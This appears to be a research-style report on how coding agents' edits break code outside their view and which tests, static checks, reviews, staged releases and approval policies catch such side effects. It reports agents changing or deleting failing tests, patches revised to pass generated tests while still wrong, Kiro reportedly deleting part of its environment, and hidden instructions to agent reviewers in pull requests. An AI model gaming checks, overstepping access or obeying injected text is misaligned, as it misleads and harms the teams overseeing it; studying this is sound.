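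These edits were wrong for the task from the start, unlike the cache and the bulk update, so SWE-Touch does not measure how often two correct changes collide. It is also unclear whether an agent should always overrule them. If the shop's owner changes a line while an agent is working and tells the agent, the owner may have changed their mind about the original request, and a careful programmer would probably ask before undoing the edit.

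## What tests, static checks and reviewers catch before a merge

Before merging a change, a team can run the existing tests, write new ones, run static checks, and ask someone to read the diff. The edit to the shop's order list could get past all four. Whether a check catches it depends mostly on whether that check covers anything the agent had not read.

### Choosing which existing tests to run

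An existing test can reveal a side effect even if nobody involved in the change knows about the dependency. The simplest approach is to run every test, which takes under three minutes for SQLAlchemy's 18,020 tests. In larger projects this takes too long or costs too much, so engineers use regression test selection, which reruns only some of the tests after each change. A selection is safe if it includes every test whose result the change could alter. A safe selection finds the same regressions as the whole suite.

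Selection tools track dependencies between modules (groups of files that build together), between files or between classes. Suppose the shop's code were in Java, and an agent lowered the login time limit in a settings file, which breaks slow payments:

| Level | Tests the tool reruns | After the edit to the settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Module | All tests in the changed module and in modules that depend on it | Reruns the payment tests along with many others |
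| File | Tests that use a changed file | Reruns the payment tests if the tool tracks settings files as well as code |
| Class | Tests that use a changed class | Reruns nothing, because no class changed |

In *Understanding and Improving Regression Test Selection in Continuous Integration*, Shi, Zhao and Marinov (2019) replayed 935 build jobs from 22 Java projects. Selecting tests by module took 79.7% as long as running every test, and selecting by class took 76.0%. The class-level tool ran only 30.6% of the tests, but the server still had to set up and compile the program. They recommend a hybrid that selects by class but reruns a module's whole test suite when a file other than source code changes. The hybrid took 77.4% as long as running every test.

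The tools missed 39 test failures, but 38 came from flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. In another 19 jobs with repeatable failures, they missed none. This is reassuring for ordinary code changes, but 19 jobs are too few to show how often the tools would miss a failure caused by a change to a settings file.

Safety also depends on the tool having a complete record of dependencies. Google's system uses build instructions to find every test target (one test or a group of tests) that depends, directly or indirectly, on the changed files. It would miss a link that isn't in those instructions, like the hidden one between the shop's order code and its sales report.

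At Google's scale, even a safe selection of tests takes a lot of computing time. In early 2016, developers submitted about one commit per second, so the system combined commits and tested them together, about every 45 minutes at busy times. Of the 5.5 million test targets in the month that Memon and colleagues analysed, only about 63,000 ever failed, so nearly all the computing time went on tests that passed every time.

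Google has since added a deliberately unsafe form of test selection. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, by Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, describes a model that scores the affected targets about every 20 minutes by how likely each is to have newly broken. It uses information such as past results, the size of the changes and their distance from the target, but not the changed code itself. Running the top quarter of targets found 85% of the commits that broke something, compared with 56% for a random quarter. A random quarter finds that many because some commits break many targets, and one failure is enough to expose them. However, about half of the harmful commits broke only one target.

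The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. Google still runs all the affected tests afterwards, so a wrong prediction only delays the discovery. These tests run after the developer has submitted the change. A team that used such predictions as its only check before a merge would let through 15% of the harmful commits that its tests could have caught.

A selection of tests can't find more faults than the whole suite. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted 60,780 small faults in or near functions that 145 real pull requests had changed, to measure what suites miss. The existing tests detected 58.6% of the faults they could check in SciPy, a scientific library, 54.0% in Qiskit, a quantum-computing library, and 16.0% in pandas, a data-analysis library.

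Some planted faults have no effect that any test could detect. Among those that either the existing tests or a test written by a model could detect, the existing tests missed 22% in SciPy, 26% in Qiskit and 79% in pandas. Charoosaei and colleagues chose pull requests with some untested lines, and for pandas they looked only at the code that reads and writes data, so the projects' tests probably miss a smaller share of faults on average.

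### Planting faults to find weak tests

Testing a test suite with planted faults is called mutation testing, and each altered version of the program is a mutant. If every test still passes on a mutant, the mutant survives, and the developer knows that the tests would miss that fault. The shop's invoice program has a line that takes the last order in the list, and its only test uses a customer with one order:

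```
last = orders[-1]       original
last = orders[0]        mutant

test: one order of €20, expected invoice €20
```

With one order, the first and last items are the same, so the test passes on both versions. If a developer adds a second order, the test fails on the mutant and would also fail when the agent reverses `list_orders`. Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, would not have revealed the weakness, because the original test already ran this line.

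Every mutant requires another run of the relevant tests, and many mutants are useless. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google limits the number of mutants. Its system creates at most one mutant per line, and only on lines that a change adds or modifies and that a test already runs. It then shows the change's author and reviewers some of the mutants that the tests did not catch. Developers initially considered 85% of the reported mutants unhelpful. One example changed the initial capacity of a list, which would be possible but pointless to test. Filters based on developers' feedback reduced the share to 11%.

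This system would not have helped when the agent reversed the order list, because it would have mutated `orders.py`, not the invoice program. It could have exposed the weak invoice test earlier, when somebody wrote the invoice code. Mutation testing on changed lines therefore protects a program mainly against later edits elsewhere. A team could also mutate the callers of an edited function, but that would require many more test runs.

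*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool that used a language model to create 4,660 possible privacy faults in Meta's code and write 571 tests to detect such faults. A filter based on line coverage alone would have discarded 277 of these tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. In the shop, such a fault could remove the ownership check from `get_order`. The matching test would log in as one customer, request another customer's order and expect a refusal. That test would have failed when the agent deleted the check.

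### Running the old and new versions side by side

Differential testing runs both versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference. Nobody has to specify the right answer in advance, so it can find broken behaviour for which no test exists. Suppose a customer bought something for €20 in March and something for €50 in June:

| Call | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| `list_orders(customer)` | March, June | June, March |
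| `prepare_invoice(customer)` | €50 | €20 |

The developer asked for the first difference, and the second is a side effect. *Testora* (2025) uses a language model to tell the two apart. The model writes tests that run the modified code, and the tool runs them on the old and new versions. If the results differ, the model compares the difference with the pull request's title, description and commit messages. A request to show the newest orders first would account for the list's new order but not for the lower invoice. A vague description, such as "clean up order code", would help the model much less.

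The tests also have to run the affected code with data that exposes the damage. A test that calls only `list_orders` would show only the intended difference, and a test using a customer with one order would show no difference at all. *DiffTestGen* (2026) uses a call graph and the project's documentation to find suitable functions from which a test can reach the changed code. It then revises the tests to run more of the modified lines in both versions. It exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of pull requests, but this figure doesn't measure how often a change did harm. In the shop, its call graph could lead to `prepare_invoice`, but not to the sales report.

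Tests generated from the old version can also protect its behaviour directly. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, describes an older repair tool called UnsatGuided that required each repair to pass tests recording how the program had behaved before. The tool introduced fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. It did little to fix incomplete repairs, improving two cases and making two worse. Tests that record a faulty program's behaviour can also preserve the fault.

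### Meta's tests for a single change

Meta generates tests that should fail on a proposed change if it contains a bug. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe the most successful version:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and lists mistakes that somebody could make in carrying it out.
2. It plants each mistake in the old version of the program.
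3. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the planted mistakes.
4. The system runs these tests on the real change and keeps any that fail.

For the shop, the model might list "another feature relies on the old order" as a risk and write a test of the invoices. Becker and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones:

| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Passed before the change and failed after it | Changes with such a failure |
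|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the change | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Treating the change itself as a planted fault | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| From the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Most of these failures were false alarms. Either the developer had intended the new behaviour, or the test was faulty, for example because it depended on internal details. Meta filtered the failures with fixed rules and a panel of language models, which cut human review by about 70%. After this filtering and a human review, Meta asked 41 engineers whether a particular change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, so about four in five of the remaining alarms were still false. Four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures.

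Meta's engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes because the message described the change in behaviour, so they did not have to read a test. That makes a false-alarm rate of 80% acceptable, which it would not be if each alarm took an afternoon to investigate. Answering about ten questions for each serious failure prevented takes little of the engineers' time, although the system also has to generate and run the tests. Meta ran it overnight, and only on changes that another model had flagged as risky. Becker and colleagues do not report how many regressions the tests missed.

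Some side effects are harder to present as a quick question. Becker and colleagues say that an engineer can easily judge whether a value should have changed from true to false, but needs far longer to judge a new order of items in a large data structure. The shop's developer asked for `list_orders` to return orders in a different sequence, so a message about that would not help. A useful message would report that invoices now charge for the oldest purchase. One of Meta's rules for spotting likely bugs flags a collection that has become empty although the change did not touch it directly, a case similar to the shop's empty sales report.

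### Tests written by the agent that made the change

An agent's own tests are the easiest new tests to get, but the agent writes them with the same partial view of the code that it had when making the edit. The shop's agent would naturally test that the newest order comes first but would have no reason to test invoices.

Many of these tests also don't check whether the code's output is correct. In a study of six models on SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues found that agents' tests printed values more often than they compared them with an expected result. Printing helps the agent see what the code does, but a test that only prints a wrong value still passes. Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts to see whether testing helped. When prompted to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so in 322 tasks where it previously had not, and still solved 359 of the 500. When told not to write tests, Kimi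 K2 Thinking used half as many input tokens and solved 304 tasks instead of 317, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To see how far a pass on generated tests can be trusted, Wu and colleagues look at an experiment with 449 tasks, in which models wrote patches and a separate tool generated the tests. Some patches passed the generated tests but failed others that the researchers had withheld. The models then revised their patches in response to the generated tests:

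| Model | Passed generated tests | Of these, failed withheld tests | Passed after revision | Of these, failed withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced 8 more patches from Claude and 9 more from GPT-4o that passed both the generated and the withheld tests. It also produced 14 more from Claude and 13 more from GPT-4o that passed only the generated tests. Revision therefore helped slightly, but it made passing the generated tests a less reliable sign that a patch was correct. A patch could fail a withheld test because it broke something or because it did not solve the task, so these figures are not regression rates.

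Both models are old, from 2024 and early 2025. The TensorBench results show that a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, could still pass all its own tests while breaking an older test. But TensorBench measures something different, so its results don't show whether newer models have improved.

Wider testing catches more faulty patches, but it also flags some that tests alone cannot show to be right or wrong. Wu and colleagues report that of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's selected tests, 68 failed when researchers ran all the developers' tests. In differential tests, 260 behaved differently from the developers' own solution. Researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

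### Tests that protect a fault

A generated test can make a regression harder to repair. Suppose the agent's reversed list is already in the shop's code, and somebody asks a model to write tests for the invoices. The model runs the program on a customer with two orders, gets an invoice for the older one and writes a test that expects this result. The test passes until a developer corrects the invoices. The developer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

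Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often model-written tests enforce a fault instead of revealing it. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and a changed version with a planted fault that the existing tests had missed, and asked for tests of the changed lines. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer. The generated test asserted that an ordinary call raises an error, which happens only because of the fault.

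In 83% to 91% of cases, the misleading test was also still protecting the fault at the end of the project history the study covered. Haiku is a small model, and it received the code without a separate description of the change's purpose. A stronger agent that knows the purpose might write fewer such tests. The method also kept revising each test until it passed on the code provided, which favors tests that match whatever that code does.

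Running the new tests on the old version as well could expose the misleading invoice test. A test of existing behaviour should pass on both versions, and this one fails on the old version. But any test of a new feature also fails there, so somebody would still have to decide which behaviours the change was meant to alter.

### Mocks and outdated tests

A test can also miss a side effect because it does not run the real code. Programmers often replace part of a program with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed answers. A mock of a payment service lets a test run without charging anyone. If the shop's invoice test replaces `list_orders` with a mock that always returns the oldest order first, the test still passes after the agent reverses the order of the real list.

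*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examines more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. Agents may have worked more often on code that needs mocks, such as connections to outside services. Hora and Robbes counted mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock" and "stub", and did not measure how many faults the tests missed. The difference is a reason to check what agents replace in their tests, but not proof that they mock too much.

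When an existing test fails after an edit, the agent has to decide whether the edit or the test is wrong. In the shop example, the developer asked for the order page to show the newest order first, so the agent should update a test that checks for the oldest order first. But if the failing test checks that the program produces an invoice for the latest purchase, the agent should leave the test alone and fix the program. An agent that assumes every failing test is outdated can remove the only evidence of a side effect.

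*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified test files rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from OpenAI Codex, which supplied most of the pull requests by July, while the share for another agent, Devin, stayed near a third. The study counts a change to an existing test's expected result the same way as a new test, so the rise could mean that tests now catch more mistakes or that agents are changing or removing more of the tests that would have caught them. A reviewer can tell which by looking first at the existing tests whose expected results the agent changed or deleted.

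### Compilers, type checkers and interface comparison

Compilers and type checkers are the most common static checks. A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects it if it contains certain errors, such as a call to a function that does not exist. A type checker checks that each part of the program receives the kind of value it expects, such as a number or a list of orders. Both usually finish in seconds or minutes, and they can read the whole program, including files the agent never opened. If the agent renames `list_orders` or adds a required argument, a type checker can report every caller in the repository that needs updating. In Python, type checking is optional and works best where programmers have written down the types.

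Interface comparison, the method Ferdous and colleagues used on pull requests, works without access to the callers' code. It can therefore flag a change that would break the shop's phone app, whose code is in another repository, but it also raises some false alarms about harmless or intended changes.

All three methods can miss a change of meaning, such as the switch of the shop's delivery charge from euros to cents:

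```
def shipping_cost(order: Order) -> int:
    return 5        # before: euros
    return 500      # after: cents

total = price + shipping_cost(order)      # in the checkout
```

After the edit, the function still has the same name, takes an order and returns a whole number. The compiler and the type checker accept it, and an interface comparison finds no difference. But the checkout now adds 500 to a price in euros. The reversed order list and the deleted ownership check also pass these checks.

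Programmers can define more specific types so that the type checker catches more of these errors. If the shop has separate types for euros and cents, the agent has to change the function's return type, and the type checker then reports an error in the checkout. But somebody has to anticipate the confusion and write the types, and the protection often ends where data leaves the program. A type checker could find code in the shop that still uses an order's old `date` field, but it would not normally connect that field with the text "date" that the sales report looks for in a file.

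### What human reviewers find

A reviewer of the shop's edit sees something like this:

```
-    return sorted(orders, key=order_date)
+    return sorted(orders, key=order_date, reverse=True)
```

The new line is correct and fulfills the request. A reviewer who reads only the diff has no more information than the agent had, and probably less. To find the side effect, the reviewer has to remember the invoice program or search for callers. In the Phoenix pull request that Farrag describes, for example, the reviewer's suggestion relied on a file outside the diff.

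In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. He cites two studies of Microsoft. In the first, from 2013, reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and questions about intent. The second, from 2015, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", which Monperrus says referred to deep logic errors. He also cites a finding that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews, and notes that code authors often wait more than a day for a response.

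But a few valuable comments can justify many minor ones, and other evidence suggests that human reviewers do find some bugs. The maintainers in METR's study judged that some agent patches that had passed every test still broke other code. At Meta, Becker and colleagues found that test failures were significantly more likely to look like real bugs on changes that people had rejected, abandoned or reverted than on changes they had accepted. The Meta evidence is weak, because models and fixed rules judged which failures looked like real bugs, and people abandon changes for many reasons.

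Human reviewers also disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each. All five agreed on only 118. The developers did not maintain the projects, so they may have lacked the knowledge that makes a maintainer's review useful.

### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

Monperrus's best argument is that an agent can read more than a human reviewer. It can examine whole files, the tests and the history of every edited function, and it can run the program. In the shop, an agent told to check every caller of `list_orders` would probably find the invoice program in seconds, while a busy colleague might approve the one-line diff without looking. However, coding agents show that an agent able to read the whole program does not necessarily do so. A reviewing agent that receives only the diff sees no more of the program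 than a person who reads only the diff.

His evidence that agents review well is less convincing. He points out that they solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but those tasks test writing patches, not reviewing them. He also cites studies in which models wrote review comments comparable to people's. If most human comments concern style, a model could match them and still be poor at finding side effects.

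Another objection is that an agent may overlook the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several agents based on different models, and training reviewers to say when they are unsure. Different models may well notice different bugs in the same code, but their agreement is no evidence that the invoices are correct if none of them opens the invoice program. Giving at least one reviewer the callers of the changed code, or the results of a differential test, would help more. Agent reviewers also introduce a new risk, because an attacker can hide instructions to them in a pull request. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

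People can know things that are not in the repository, such as the accountant's monthly spreadsheet or the bank's complaint about fast payment retries. Monperrus accepts this, and would keep human review for high-risk changes and for those that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". Such changes can be hard to recognise. Reversing a list looks routine, so under his proposal an agent would probably approve it without consulting anyone.

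He could reply that a human reviewer might not know about the spreadsheet either, and that requiring a review does not make it careful. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and he expects reviewers under that pressure to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Reviewers are already falling behind in open-source projects. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample of rejected agent pull requests, the most common main reason for rejection was a lack of meaningful review.

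Monperrus reports no experiment of his own. A direct test would give human and agent reviewers the same set of changes, some with known side effects in other files, and the same time or budget. Researchers would count the side effects each group found and the harmless changes it blocked. They should also vary what the reviewers receive, from the diff alone to the full repository with test results, because otherwise a difference between people and agents could come from how much of the program each group read.

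## Which changes can be delegated without a person checking each one

Human review takes time and misses some side effects, so a team might sensibly merge some of an agent's changes without it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The team can limit the possible damage beforehand.
2. Automatic checks will catch most of the damage.
3. People will notice whatever gets through and can undo it cheaply.

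If a change meets all three conditions, a mistake does little harm and a reviewer's time is better spent elsewhere. This is true even if agents make more mistakes than people, but the team has to know which changes meet the conditions.

### Changes that meet the three conditions

A team can try to limit damage by predicting what a change will affect (impact analysis), but these predictions miss too much to rely on alone. The team can also restrict what a change can reach, for example by keeping the agent away from the live database or releasing the change to only a few customers. These restrictions protect against effects that nobody predicted, if they are set up correctly.

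The project's tests and the kind of change determine how much the automatic checks catch. For example, a compiler reports an error if code still calls a renamed function by its old name, but not if an amount is switched from euros to cents.

The table applies the three conditions to some possible changes to the online shop:

| Change | Can the team limit the damage? | Will checks catch most of it? | Can people notice and undo the rest cheaply? |
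|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | Yes | There is little to catch | Yes |
| Rename a variable inside one function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add an optional page that only reads data | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Convert stored data to a new format | Partly | Partly | Not once the old data is gone |
| Change the interface that the phone app uses | No | No, if the callers' code is elsewhere | Only slowly |
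| Change who may open an order | No | Only if a test tries a forbidden action | No |

A data migration rewrites stored data in a new form. Suppose an agent merges the shop's fields for street and flat number into a single address field. The tests pass, but some customers had typed delivery instructions into the flat number field, and the migration dropped anything there that wasn't a number. Restoring the old code doesn't bring the instructions back. The shop could restore a backup of the database, but it would then have to re-enter every order placed since the backup.

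A published interface is one that people outside the team use. The team can't list everyone who relies on it, so it can't limit the damage from a bad change or run all the callers' tests. Undoing the change may also cause a second round of failures, because some outside programmers will already have adapted to the new version.

Changes to access rules can fail all three conditions, as deleting the ownership check in `get_order` did. Even if someone notices the missing check, restoring it doesn't help a customer whose address a stranger has already read.

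Teams can often split a risky change so that only a small part needs a person's approval. In the migration, the agent could add the new address field, fill it in and leave the old fields untouched. If the new field is wrong, the shop can delete it and lose nothing. A person has to approve only the later step that removes the old fields. An agent can likewise add a new version of an interface alongside the old one and let a person decide when to withdraw the old version.

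### When a review is worth its cost

An invented example shows how the three conditions combine. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of causing a side effect, automatic checks catch 80% of side effects, and each side effect that gets through costs the shop $20,000. A review costs $75 and catches half of what the checks missed.

```
chance that a side effect passes the checks = 5% × 20%     = 1%
expected loss without a review              = 1% × $20,000 = $200
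loss that a review prevents                 = $200 / 2     = $100
gain after paying for the review            = $100 − $75   = $25
```

The review is worth doing. If a side effect would cost only $2,000, the expected loss would be $20, and a $75 review would reduce it by only $10. With the other numbers unchanged, a review pays for itself when a side effect would cost more than $15,000.

The amount a review saves is a product, so doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the chance of a side effect. What matters most in practice is therefore the input with the widest range of plausible values. The table varies one input at a time:

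| Input | Value in the example | Possible range | What a review saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a side effect | 5% | 1% to 45% | $20 to $900 |
| Share that checks catch | 80% | 95% to 21% | $25 to $395 |
| Share of the rest that a reviewer catches | 50% | 10% to 90% | $20 to $180 |
| Loss from one side effect | $20,000 | $200 to $2,000,000 | $1 to $10,000 |

The 1% to 45% range comes from studies of agents' changes, but it includes every kind of regression, so the chance of a side effect outside the agent's view is probably lower. The 21% is the share of detectable planted faults that the pandas tests caught in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment. The remaining ranges are guesses, and nobody has measured how many side effects reviewers find after the automatic checks pass.

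The loss matters most, and a team's own records can be a poor guide to it. Suppose 99 out of 100 escaped side effects cost the shop $100 each and the other, a leak of customer data, costs about $2 million. The average is about $20,000. But a shop that has had 50 escaped side effects has a 61% chance of having seen only $100 losses, in which case it would conclude that reviews are pointless. An average also understates the harm to a small company that a $2 million loss would bankrupt. Such a company might reasonably pay more than $100 for a review that saves $100 on average.

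The example leaves out some benefits of review, such as finding ordinary bugs and spreading knowledge of the code. But its assumption that reviewers catch half of the remaining side effects may be too optimistic, because those that pass every check are probably the hardest to see. Improving the checks to catch 90% of side effects instead of 80% would also save $100 per change, without the shop paying a reviewer each time.

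### Releasing a change in stages

Whether a team can undo a mistake cheaply depends largely on how it releases changes. In a staged release, it gives a change to a small share of users or machines first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. The shop could release a new order page like this:

1. The agent puts the new code behind a feature switch, a setting that turns code on or off without a new release. The team installs the code with the switch off, so customers see no difference.
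2. The team turns the switch on for 1% of customers.
3. Monitoring software compares those customers with the others, for example on error messages, page speed and completed purchases.
4. If the numbers look normal after a day, the team extends the new page to 10% of customers, then to half, then to everybody.
5. If the numbers get worse, the team turns the switch off. For a fault in code that the switch doesn't control, it rolls back, which means reinstalling the previous version.

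If the shop has 10,000 customers and the new page crashes, at most 100 people see the crash, and the team can fix it within minutes. The wrong invoices would be harder to spot, because the invoice program would run without errors and print a believable total. Monitoring would reveal the fault only if somebody had set it up to compare invoices with purchases. Otherwise the shop would have to wait for complaints, which might arrive after every customer has the new version.

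Small groups are also unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000 and the first stage covers 100 orders, the chance of seeing it is about 1%. To have a 95% chance, the shop would need about 30,000 orders. A fault that takes a long time to show up can go unnoticed through every stage, as with the accountant who looks at the order list only at the end of the month.

Some harm is permanent by the time anybody notices it, because switching off the new code doesn't recall an email or restore deleted data. Releasing the code to 1% of customers first doesn't limit the damage to those customers if the code writes faulty records to a database that everybody shares.

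### A July fix that failed in November

Other faults appear only under conditions that don't occur during the release. On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. Microsoft traced the outage to a July update meant to fix an earlier problem on the network gateway servers that handle connections to the service. Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), describes a staged release over several weeks with no sign of trouble. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months.

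Under heavy load, a defect in the update made processes on a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would not have caused disruption without the defect. When some servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80%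 of the servers had stopped responding.

All three premises of the argument for delegation failed in this case. The barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not contain it, and the tests missed the defect. People noticed the outage at once but could not quickly undo its cause. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president whom Constantin quotes, wrote that the company's usual rollback, staged releases and feature switches could not quickly revert a change that was several months old. In general, reinstalling an old version also removes every later improvement, which other code may now depend on.

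Microsoft's engineers instead wrote a new update that reverted the faulty code. They began installing it at 7:20 UTC on Friday, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), 15 hours after the start time given in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft had an easier task in October 2025, when a faulty configuration disrupted its Azure cloud service. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how the company blocked further changes and returned its servers to the last configuration known to work. The recovery still took more than six hours.

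Microsoft said that the November outage was not related to AI agents, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). The outage is therefore evidence about release safeguards, not agents' code. The defect was also in the update itself, so a careful reader of that code might have found it, and the edit may not have been locally reasonable. But a team that relies on staged release to catch faults in changes nobody has read should expect some faults to appear only after the easy way of undoing them is gone.

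### Incidents involving AI tools, and a survey

Two public disputes at Amazon show how hard it is to trace an outage to an agent's change. In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for about 13 hours in one mainland China region. According to AI Incident Database's *Kiro*, engineers had reportedly let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in.

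Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. An AWS spokesperson added, in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, that Kiro requests authorization by default. Misconfigured access and a bad choice by the tool could both have contributed, since access controls only determine what the tool can delete. Either way, deleting a running environment is different from a code edit that breaks a caller the agent hasn't seen.

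The other dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which means its limits on damage had failed.

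Amazon says that the tool gave bad advice because its information was out of date, and that a person followed that advice. Neither dispute includes a confirmed case of an agent's code edit causing an outage elsewhere. Such cases could still be common, because companies rarely have a reason to publish what an agent had read before an edit.

A survey gives a much more alarming picture. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The respondents, who worked at large American and British companies with complex, critical software, also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before their teams fully understand it. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, sponsored the survey, and the research firm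 Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

Undo has a commercial interest in such results. More importantly, the 81% counts companies, not changes. If a company merged 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, a 0.17% risk per change would give it an 81% chance of at least one incident. The figure also isn't compared with incidents from code that people wrote without AI, and "linked to" could cover anything from an agent's faulty edit to bad advice. The survey is good evidence that these leaders see a problem, but a team can't use it to estimate the risk of merging a change without reading it.

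### Three approval policies

A team can have a person approve every change, require approval only for risky changes, or let automatic checks decide alone. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes a year, and each has the same 1% chance of a side effect that passes the checks. A side effect costs $2,000 for 900 routine changes and much more for 100 sensitive ones. Reviews again cost $75 and catch half of what the checks miss. The table adds the cost of reviews to the expected losses for a year:

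| Policy | If a sensitive side effect costs $20,000 | If it costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every change | $94,000 | $184,000 |
| A person approves only sensitive changes | $35,500 | $125,500 |
| Automatic checks decide alone | $38,000 | $218,000 |

At $20,000, approval by risk is only slightly cheaper than no approval, and reviewing everything is the most expensive policy. At $200,000, no approval becomes the most expensive. The table assumes that the shop can tell which changes are sensitive and which aren't, but telling them apart is the main difficulty with approval by risk.

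Having a person approve every change avoids that difficulty. It also lets people object based on knowledge that isn't in the repository. But the policy works only if reviewers keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta (2026)* reports that the amount of code per change merged by a person more than doubled in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth, and the share of changes that got a timely review fell. A reviewer with three times as much code to read will probably catch fewer side effects in each change.

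Automatic checks are fast and as thorough on the last change of the day as on the first. If every change that passes them is accepted without review, developers also have a strong reason to improve them. This policy suits a small tool with good tests and no stored data, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. It also suits the shop's help pages. For access rules, it prevents a mistake only if somebody has written a test for the forbidden action.

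RADAR, Meta's system for approving changes by risk, first sorts changes by who or what made them and excludes ineligible ones. It then applies fixed rules, a risk score from a machine-learning model, a review by a language model and a final set of automatic checks. Changes that pass every stage go in without human review. Their median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. Meta's researchers conclude that RADAR did not compromise safety during its gradual rollout. But RADAR handles the changes it rates least risky, which would probably have been quicker to review and less likely to cause trouble anyway. A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers.

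Reports conflict over whether Amazon has adopted stricter approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the *Financial Times*'s claim that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon denies this, according to Fortune (2026). NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day programme in which changes to 335 critical retail systems need two reviews. This programme would base review requirements on the importance of the system rather than the use of AI, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial. AWS has confirmed one stricter rule, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which Amazon added after the Kiro incident.

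An agent that rates the risk of its own change has the same partial view it had when making the edit, so its rating can miss the same side effects. The shop's agent never opened the invoice program, so it would have rated the reversed order list as safe, which would have been reasonable given the information it had. Ferdous and colleagues found that confidence scores were almost no help in identifying agents' pull requests with potential breaking changes.

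A high risk rating from an agent is still useful. If the agent reports that a change looks dangerous or that it could not find all the callers, the team should send the change to a person. A low rating shouldn't override other evidence that a change needs review. A program can look for such evidence without relying on the agent's account, by checking whether the edited function has callers in files the agent never opened, or whether the change touches stored data, a published interface or an access rule. The check for callers would have sent the reversed order list to a reviewer.

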